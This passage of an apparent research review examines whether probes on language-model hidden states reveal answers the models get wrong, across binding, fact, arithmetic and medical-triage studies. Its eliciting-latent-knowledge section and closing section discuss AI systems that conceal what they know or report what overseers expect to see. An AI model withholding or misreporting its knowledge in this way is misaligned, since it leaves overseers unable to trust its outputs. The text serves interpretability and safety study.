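| 143,000 (end) | 193 | −0.007 | −0.179 to 0.162 | 14.0% | 18.1% |

At the end of training, the test showed no advantage for the state on errors. On all 250 test prompts, the difference was 0.096, with an interval of −0.051 to 0.238, which also includes zero.

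A test of this size can reliably detect only a fairly large advantage. The interval on errors implies a standard error of about 0.087, so the test would detect a true difference of about 0.24 80% of the time. For comparison, a decoder that assigns equal probability to each of the six listed tasks has a log loss of $\ln 6 = 1.79$. Detecting a difference of 0.05 as reliably would take about 4,600 wrong answers.

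A more serious problem is that the state decoder was right on only 14% of the errors, less than the 16.7% expected from guessing at random among the six listed tasks. In the separate implementation with six bindings, a probe at a better layer was right on 95% of the same model's errors. The comparison was supposed to explain why a probe succeeds where the model fails, but this probe was also wrong on most of the errors.

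The design made the state hard to decode, because the state decoder had to fit 2,048 weights per candidate from only 20 training examples per candidate. The logit decoder had the same number of examples but only 25 weights per candidate. The logits are a linear function of the final state, so any linear decoder of the logits is also a linear decoder of the state. With enough data, the state decoder would therefore do at least as well as the logit decoder, so the large difference at step 1,000 must come from overfitting.

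The logits give a weak hint of progress between the two checkpoints. The median gap between the winning candidate and the right one fell from 2.9 to 1.6, and the share of errors on which the right candidate came second rose from 5% to 22%. That share would be about 20% if the model had only learned to favour the six listed tasks, so the ranking adds little evidence of the binding itself.

A better test would give one decoder the logits and another the logits plus the state. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed this method to measure what a representation adds to a baseline. They count only information that a chosen class of decoders, such as linear ones, can extract. Without this restriction, an encrypted document and its plain text would count as equally informative about the document's topic.

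### How the gap develops in training

Pythia's developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, so Ravulapalli and Chadha could follow the errors over time. They sorted the wrong answers on 400 prompts by whether the probe was right and whether the model gave the correct task a probability of at least 1/6, chance level for the six listed tasks.

| Wrong answers | Step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
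|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right, probability at least 1/6 | 11 | 10 | 22 | 78 |
| Probe right, probability below 1/6 | 64 | 64 | 134 | 147 |
| Probe wrong, probability at least 1/6 | 34 | 37 | 24 | 7 |
| Probe wrong, probability below 1/6 | 221 | 210 | 126 | 40 |
| Total | 330 | 321 | 306 | 272 |

The probe was right on 23% of the model's errors at step 1,000 and 83% at the end of training. At the end, the model assigned the right task a probability of at least 1/6 on 35% of the errors where the probe was right and 15% of those where it was wrong. At the three earlier checkpoints, both shares were between 13% and 16%. The output scores late in training therefore seem to reflect part of what the probe reads.

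The 147 errors with a correct probe and a low probability look more like lost information. But the right answer also gets a low score in the counterexample, and that score still identifies it. Ravulapalli and Chadha chose a new probe layer for each checkpoint and did not record which prompt was which, so we can't tell from the counts whether the same prompts moved between groups.

By the end of training, a probe on the final state was right on about 38% of all prompts, 32 percentage points below the probe on the best layer. Comparing the final state with the logits therefore misses most of the decline in readability, which happens in earlier layers.

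The separate implementation used one fixed layer. Its probe accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, while the model's own accuracy reached 61%. The researchers detected no difference in when the two began to rise, so the results do not show that the binding becomes readable before the model starts to answer correctly. In the smaller Pythia-410M, the gap between probe and model accuracy did not clearly grow.

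Ravulapalli and Chadha also repeated the steering experiment during training. The table shows how many errors they repaired by steering towards the correct task, towards the task the probe decoded, or in a random direction.

| Model | Training step | Errors | Correct task | Decoded task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
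| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

At step 8,000, steering towards the correct task repaired 80% of Pythia-1.4B's errors, although the probe in the previous table was right on only 23% of them. In most of these repairs, the researchers supplied an answer that the probe could not read from the state. Such a repair is therefore evidence that later layers respond to steering, but not that the model already had the answer.

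The share of errors repaired by steering toward the probe's decoded task rose from 19% to 64%. Either the probe became more accurate or the model became more responsive to steering, and Ravulapalli and Chadha say that their totals can't separate the two. But the totals do give a minimum for how often the probe was wrong. Steering toward the decoded task is identical to steering toward the correct task when the probe is right, so the results can differ only when it is wrong. At step 8,000, the number of repairs differed by 183 out of 298 errors, so the probe was wrong on at least 61% of them. At the end of training, the same calculation gives at least 25%.

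Steering towards the correct task improved only from 80% to 89% over this period, so better targets probably explain most of the gain in Pythia-1.4B. In Pythia-6.9B, both kinds of steering became much more successful, so greater responsiveness may have contributed.

Later training can also change the probe's accuracy. When OLMo-2-7B's developers fine-tuned it on examples of good replies, the model's errors fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 and probe accuracy rose from 79% to 95%. In a version of Olmo-3-7B trained by reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model fell from 86% to 71%, while the accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79%. A drop in accuracy can therefore come partly from using a probe fitted to an earlier version of the model.

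### Probes that solve the task themselves

The second claim fails if the probe works out the answer itself. An extreme decoder could reconstruct the prompt from the hidden states and then search it for Maria's name. Nikolaou and colleagues built the first half of such a decoder. Their algorithm reconstructs the prompt from left to right, trying possible tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed hidden state. Given the hidden states of all tokens at one layer of GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error. With a text search added, it could in principle find the correct answer every time a model answers a binding test wrongly, even if the model were untrained.

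Ordinary probes are weaker, but they can also learn a task themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They randomly gave each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags.

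| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on real part-of-speech labels, but the probe with a hidden layer is almost as accurate on random labels. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, that probe scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on random ones.

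Pimentel and colleagues object that such control tasks are unlike real ones. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, but its random tag never changes, so the best control probe simply memorizes each word's tag. Researchers can instead design the control around the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a chain of reasoning can be patched successfully. Patching succeeds more often at early positions, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes still beat the control probes by 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B. A location probe would need a similar control if some target positions were more common than others.

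Memorization can't explain the binding results, because each prompt has new pairs and the name "Maria" alone predicts nothing. An untrained network is a more useful control here. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this baseline after showing that a simple probe on a randomly initialized BERT model could predict the sentiment of film reviews with better than trivial accuracy. Early Pythia checkpoints come close to this baseline. If the probe did the lookup itself, it should have worked about as well at step 1,000 as at the end, but it was right on 23% of the model's errors at first and 83% later. So in Pythia-1.4B, training is probably most of the reason the binding is readable.

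The evidence is weaker when the model has to compute the answer. In a task about the changing contents of boxes, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that probes decoded the initial contents with 54% to 87% accuracy but the current contents with at most 29%. In four code models running real Python functions, probes for a variable's final value did no better than guessing among the values present. These probes may mostly detect what the prompt states.

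### Removing a decoded property

To test the fourth claim, researchers can remove the decoded information and check whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the hidden states.
2. Remove from every state the directions that the classifier uses.
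3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until none does clearly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let the model predict words from the altered states.

The control was to remove the same number of random directions. BERT had to predict each word with that word still in the input, and its accuracy was 94% before any directions were removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without property | Word accuracy without random directions |
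|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, yet removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not predict how much the removal hurt. For detailed parts of speech, part of the damage comes from removing so many directions (585 of 768).

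The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers can sometimes rebuild it. The model may also have another way to reach the same answer. So if removing a property has no effect, this suggests but doesn't prove that the model doesn't use it.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran a similar test on a lookup task. They trained two-layer models to close nested brackets, which requires finding the matching opening bracket. Probes could decode how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart two of them were in the nesting structure, but removing the directions for either had almost no effect. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its match lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4. Further tests suggested that the decodable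 directions help to steer attention, so calling them unused would be too strong.

A removal test could also show whether the position decoded in the key-value task is only a by-product of the lookup. In the binding task, researchers could take prompts the model answers correctly and remove the directions that separate the tasks. If accuracy fell much further than it did after removing random directions, this would support the claim that the model normally uses the directions that separate the tasks.

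Even a probe whose overall direction affects the output can rely partly on features that don't affect it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's hidden states into many separate features. Removing features important to both the probe and the model changed the answer in 10.5% of cases on average over five runs, compared with 5.9% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

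### What changed queries and steering add

The changed-query control and the steering results address much of this criticism. When only the name in the query changes, the decoded task changes with it, and pushing the state towards the decoded task corrects far more errors than a random push. A second implementation by Ravulapalli and colleagues, with four bindings and no filler, strengthens the changed-query result. Probes were right on 47% to 80% of errors in eight more models, against a baseline of 25%. They also changed the query in four models, where the probes decoded the new person's task 73% to 87% of the time and the original person's task at most 13%.

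*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) raises the possibility that, in written reasoning, a probe that seems to decode the final answer may instead be decoding the candidate the model is about to mention. These results also rule out that explanation for binding errors. In a binding error, the model is about to write the wrong task, so a probe that decoded only the next word would be wrong every time.

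It remains unclear whether steering uses the model's normal route to the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a toy network where it would not. For an input $x$, the network's hidden units $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Since $h_2$ is always zero, the output normally depends only on $h_3$.

Suppose the input is 1, so the state is (1, 0, 1). Researchers then replace the part of the state that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part of the state for input 3. The state becomes (2, 1, 1) and the output is 3, as it would be for input 3, but the patch works through a unit that the network never uses on its own. Researchers disagree about whether this effect explains a case reported in a real language model.

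Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing any such intervention with copying the whole hidden state. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to reverse the model's verdict on a film review moved the output three times as far as switching the whole review did. They trace most of this excess to training methods that reward a larger effect. The steering vectors in the binding study come from average hidden states, so this cause does not apply to them directly. But the vectors are half as long as the hidden state and may push it to values it never takes on normal prompts. Copying the whole state from a prompt whose answer is the decoded task would provide the missing comparison.

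Restricting causal tests to simple linear directions also matters, because they can otherwise be too flexible, just as probes can. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a causal analysis with no limit on how it maps hidden states to variables can match any network to any algorithm.

For small open models on short synthetic prompts, the evidence supports the claim that the last token's state contains a linearly readable signal for the queried binding on some wrong answers, and that changing the state along related directions can correct the answer. It doesn't establish that the unmodified model uses those directions. It also doesn't establish where the error begins, since a strong enough change to the state can override a mistake made in an earlier or later layer.

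The link to practical failures is also untested. Ravulapalli and Chadha began with 11,583 attempts by coding agents to fix software. In 27% of the failed attempts, the agent opened a file that needed a change but never edited it. The agent may have had the information and not acted on it, but it may equally have misjudged what the file needed. Nobody has yet run a probe on those attempts.

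## Comparison with hidden knowledge of facts and judgements

Researchers have reported gaps between hidden states and outputs not only for long inputs but also for facts learned in training, sums and medical judgements. They often use the term "latent knowledge" for information that can be extracted from a model's internal states but is not expressed in its outputs.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

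In their 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu illustrate the problem with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look reassuring even if the system's internal states encoded the theft. Training the system to answer questions about the diamond may not help, because people can label only the cases they understand. In those cases, a system that reports its internal information gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe.

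Experiments with target passages avoid this difficulty. The researchers place the passage themselves, so they have the true label for every prompt and can train and check a probe directly.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used no labels to search the hidden states for a direction with the logical properties of truth, such as opposite values for a statement and its negation. Across six models and ten datasets, answers read from this direction were on average 4% more accurate than the models' own. However, logical consistency is not enough to identify truth, because any consistent person's opinions also give a statement and its negation opposite values.

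### Choosing among sampled answers

Later studies of stored facts trained probes on labelled answers. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) used ten datasets and trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

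The researchers then sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. Asked which Welsh town became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe picked Blaenavon, which is right. For some kinds of error, choosing this way raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points. The overall results for the base version of Mistral-7B depend strongly on the task:

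| Way of choosing the answer | Trivia questions | Mathematics | Pronoun resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 63% | 25% | 69% |
| Random sample | 54% | 36% | 58% |
| Most common sample | 65% | 49% | 62% |
| Probe | 62% | 60% | 83% |

Of these tasks, only the trivia questions mainly test stored facts, and the probe did not help overall on them. In the other two tasks, the prompt contains most of what the model needs. The pronoun task has just two candidates, so a probe that detects a wrong answer also identifies the right one.

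Large gains within one kind of error can also overstate what a probe adds. On trivia questions where the base model mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, greedy decoding was right 3% of the time and the probe 27%. A random sample was right 20% of the time, so most of the improvement came from not taking the model's usual answer.

### Answers ranked first but never generated

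Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined hidden knowledge more strictly. For each question they pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

They calculate $K$ both with scores from the model's output probabilities and with scores from a linear probe. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a clearly higher average $K$ than any output score does. For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but BMW has an engine called B58.

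| Candidate | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | almost 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

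The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but it gives even the best answer a probability below one half, so it would have rejected every candidate if used as a true-or-false test.

The full study covers about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output score. The difference was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. The best output score was always the probability of "True", which needs no training, whereas the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions. Some of the gap may therefore come from training, as in the binding study.

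On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had added that answer by hand from a database, while the wrong answers came from the model, so the probe might simply give higher scores to names the model rarely writes. This is less likely because the correct answers in the probe's training examples were the ones the model gave under greedy decoding. Adding wrong names from the same database would test this explanation.

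The probe's better ranking of answers modestly improved accuracy. Across the three models, greedy decoding answered 21.2% of questions correctly, and selecting the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy with the probe would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

Gekhman et al. and Orgad et al. both probe a state that the model computes after a candidate answer is in the text, so their probes measure whether that state distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In the binding and key-value tests, the probe reads the state from which the model produces its wrong answer. A model could pass the first kind of test and fail the second, much as a person may recognize a name without being able to recall it.

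### Recall or truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) object in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes for correctness mostly detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject. For example, Barack Obama's name often occurs near "Chicago", and this association can lead a model to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" wrongly.

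To separate such errors from others, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change exceeded the average for right answers, they classed the error as driven by an association. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 errors of this kind and 7,381 others. The table gives the AUROC of different signals for separating each kind of error from right answers, where 0.5 is chance.

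| Signal | Errors from associations | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views alone predicted the other errors almost as well as the probes did. Those errors mostly concern obscure subjects, so a probe could detect them from the subject's obscurity without any information about the answer. But the best probe scored 0.69 on errors from associations, which is above chance, so it may be detecting more than recall.

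The objection is strongest against probes that compare answers to different questions. Gekhman and colleagues rank answers to the same question, so the subject's fame cannot help the probe. The probe can still benefit from how closely each candidate answer is associated with the subject, since "Chicago" and "Honolulu" differ in how often they appear near "Obama".

Facts drawn afresh for each prompt, as in the binding task, avoid both problems, because training does not lead the model to associate a name with one task more than another. The probe also predicts the task itself, which a general signal of confidence or familiarity would not be enough to identify. Location probes on real documents are also partly protected, because remembering that Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize does not reveal which document states it. The model must still compare the documents with the question or with the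 remembered name.

Fresh facts rule out misleading associations from training, but the prompt can still create its own. In the long-distance binding test, for example, the filler repeated the competing value twelve times. Only a balanced prompt rules out associations of this kind.

### Sums and their parts

With sums, the prompt supplies the numbers but the model has to compute the answer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B additions such as 652 + 185 and trained probes at the equals sign to predict the hundreds digit of the correct sum. The model gets only about 1% of such sums wrong, so they selected 800 sums, half of which it had answered wrongly. In the last layers, the better probes were right more than 90% of the time.

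That figure covers right and wrong answers together. Since the model was right on half the sums, the inequality from the key-value test gives a minimum for the errors:

$$\frac{0.90 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 80\%$$

A random guess among the eight digits in the dataset would be right 12.5% of the time. If the model's errors are usually off by one hundred, as in the paper's example of 2,745 instead of 2,645, a fairer baseline is a guess between the two neighbours of the wrong digit, which would be right 50% of the time. The probes clearly did better than both baselines.

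But the probe might be doing the addition. A linear classifier can add: if the hidden state encodes the sizes of the two numbers, $a$ and $b$, the probe can give each digit $c$ the score

$$f_c = \frac{c\,(a+b)}{100} - \frac{c\,(c+1)}{2}$$

The hundreds digit of the sum always has the highest score. For 652 + 185 = 837, the digits 7, 8 and 9 score 30.59, 30.96 and 30.33, so the probe would output 8 even if the model had never added anything.

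Two results in the paper count against this explanation. First, probes could read the digits of both numbers at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the hundreds digit of the sum became readable only in much later layers. If the probes needed only the two numbers, they should have succeeded in earlier layers. Second, a simple regression from the hidden state to the digit failed at every layer, although it could also have used the sizes of $a$ and $b$. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result. This is a weaker claim than saying that the probes find a finished answer the model failed to output.

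Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a different pattern in two much larger open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion). The models had to answer questions such as "What is the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon?" without written reasoning, but the researchers put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. With 50 filler items, accuracy rose from 21% to 24% in DeepSeek V3 and from 27% to 36% in Kimi K2.

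Applying the logit lens to the filler tokens gave the most probable number at each layer. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the first atomic number (74) appeared early in the filler, the second (6) later, and the sum (80) in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both atomic numbers were still readable but the sum was not, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

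Copying the filler's stored keys and values from one question to another changed the answers, so the later computation uses them. In pairs of questions that differed in only one fact, copying just the 12 positions where that fact was readable produced 93% of the effect of copying the whole filler region.

The two studies need not conflict. Near the output, the logit lens shows roughly what the model is about to answer, so the right sum can hardly rank first when the model is about to give a wrong one. A trained probe might still find the right sum there, as it did in Gemma. The larger models add a clear case of a model encoding the relevant facts but not the answer. A probe for the two atomic numbers would succeed on these errors, but the missing step would be the addition, which making the atomic numbers easier to read would not supply.

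### Hazards in patient messages

Basu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 400 patient messages and case descriptions, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's replies flagged 65 of the hazards, a sensitivity of 45%. A probe on its hidden states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the sensitivity from the AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action.

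Subtracting the model's sensitivity from the probe's AUROC is not meaningful. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random hazard above a random harmless case, while sensitivity counts only hazards and depends on how readily the model flags a case. A model that flagged everything would have a sensitivity of 100% without distinguishing hazards from harmless cases. Accuracy is a fairer comparison because it counts both kinds of case. The probe was right on 96% of cases and the model on 281 of 400, or 70%.

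The cases also came from two sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A rule that called every physician-written case a hazard would classify 80% of the cases correctly, with an AUROC of 0.83, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting writing style.

Style cannot explain the whole result, though. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a harmless case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means the probe misranked about 680 of them. In 11,232 of the pairs, both cases come from the same source. Even if every mistake were among these same-source pairs, the probe would have ranked 94% of them correctly.

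A more serious doubt is that the probe may respond to individual words. It reads the average state over all input tokens, and its AUROC is already 0.96 at layer 0, before the model has done most of its processing. Messages about overdoses and allergic reactions contain distinctive words, so a classifier that only counts words would be the natural control. If it did equally well, the wording of the messages could explain the probe's accuracy, which would then be weak evidence about what the model had concluded from them.

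Grading also inflates the gap. The original method searched replies for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined version raised sensitivity from 45% to 73% and cut the misses from 79 to 39. About half of the original misses may therefore have been replies that did recommend action.

### Why repair works in some tasks and not others

Ravulapalli and colleagues present bindings as an exception to earlier findings that the errors probes detect are hard to correct. The table compares their steering results with two other attempts.

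| Study | Model and task | Repair | Errors corrected | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravulapalli and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B, bindings | Steering towards the decoded task | 67% | 93% |
| Ravulapalli and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, bindings | Steering towards the decoded task | 29% | 79% |
| Basu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hazards | Steering from missed towards detected hazards | 24% | 94% |
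| Sun and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, addition steps | Asking again when a probe flags an error | 12% | 100% of 22 |

For the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, steering helped about as much on one task as on the other. It raised accuracy on bindings by 11.2 points and the share of hazards detected by 10.4 points, from 65 to 80 out of 144. The large successes with bindings came from Pythia and OLMo models, which these studies did not test on triage. The apparent difference between tasks is therefore partly due to the models tested.

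The triage figure is less reliable than it looks. Basu and colleagues calculated the steering direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, and they did not test a random direction at the strength that corrected 19 of the 79 misses. At half that strength, a random direction corrected three misses and lost nine correct detections, so the chosen direction probably mattered. The net gain was still growing at the highest strength they tried. But they report the effect only on hazards, and steering the model towards flagging hazards could also cause false alarms on harmless messages.

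Their other methods did worse. In a second model, Steerling-8B, they suppressed concepts associated with hazards, which corrected 17 of 85 misses but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Suppressing random concepts had a similar effect. Changing 20 hazard-related features in Qwen with a sparse autoencoder altered none of the classifications.

Having a specific target for each prompt, as in the binding task, probably matters more than the topic. A probe that detects a wrong trivia answer does not supply the right one, and the model may never have learned it. Cheang and colleagues classified 84% of Llama 3 8B's errors as not depending strongly on anything the model associated with the subject. Missing knowledge could explain why Roy and colleagues failed to correct trivia answers, since steering cannot bring out a fact the model doesn't have.

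Similarly, fine-tuning a model to refuse questions worked better when its errors came from gaps in knowledge than when they came from misleading associations. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse questions where its errors did not come from associations, and it then refused 82% of new questions of that kind. When they trained it on errors that did come from associations, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

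When a detector flagged an arithmetic step, Sun and colleagues added a sentence such as "That step looks suspicious" and let the model recompute the step, which corrected about 21 of 178 detected errors. They did not tell the model which digit the probe had decoded, whereas restating the decoded task usually helped in the binding study. Supplying the decoded digit would show whether its absence explains the difference in results.

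Long replies are also harder to correct. A binding answer is one token, so changing one logit can correct it, whereas a triage reply can run to 300 tokens and counts as repaired only if the right recommendation appears somewhere in it. Changing the prompt may suit such tasks better than changing hidden states. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites AxBench, a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than methods based on their internal states.

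### Failing to use information and withholding it

Lu and colleagues describe their result as "know but don't tell", which can suggest that the model withholds what it has found. Withholding would mean that the model could have used the information to answer correctly, but an instruction or its training favoured a different answer. This possibility makes latent knowledge a safety concern, and showing it requires different evidence from showing that a model simply failed to use information.

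The main passage-location and binding experiments gave the models no reason to withhold anything, because each prompt or training objective called for a correct answer. Errors also increased with more documents or repeated competitors, as one would expect if lookup fails under load. The results do not require concealment as an explanation.

Burns and colleagues came closer to testing concealment. They prompted models to generate incorrect answers and found that the answers read from the direction in the hidden states remained accurate. This is still a mild case of concealment, because the models were instructed in the prompt to answer wrongly and had not been trained to mislead a probe.

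In a similar test for passages, researchers would tell a model to name any document except the one containing the answer, then apply a location probe trained on ordinary prompts. Orgad and colleagues found that correctness probes trained on one dataset rarely outperformed the model's logits alone when tested on another. A probe trained on accidental errors might likewise fail when the wrong answer is deliberate.
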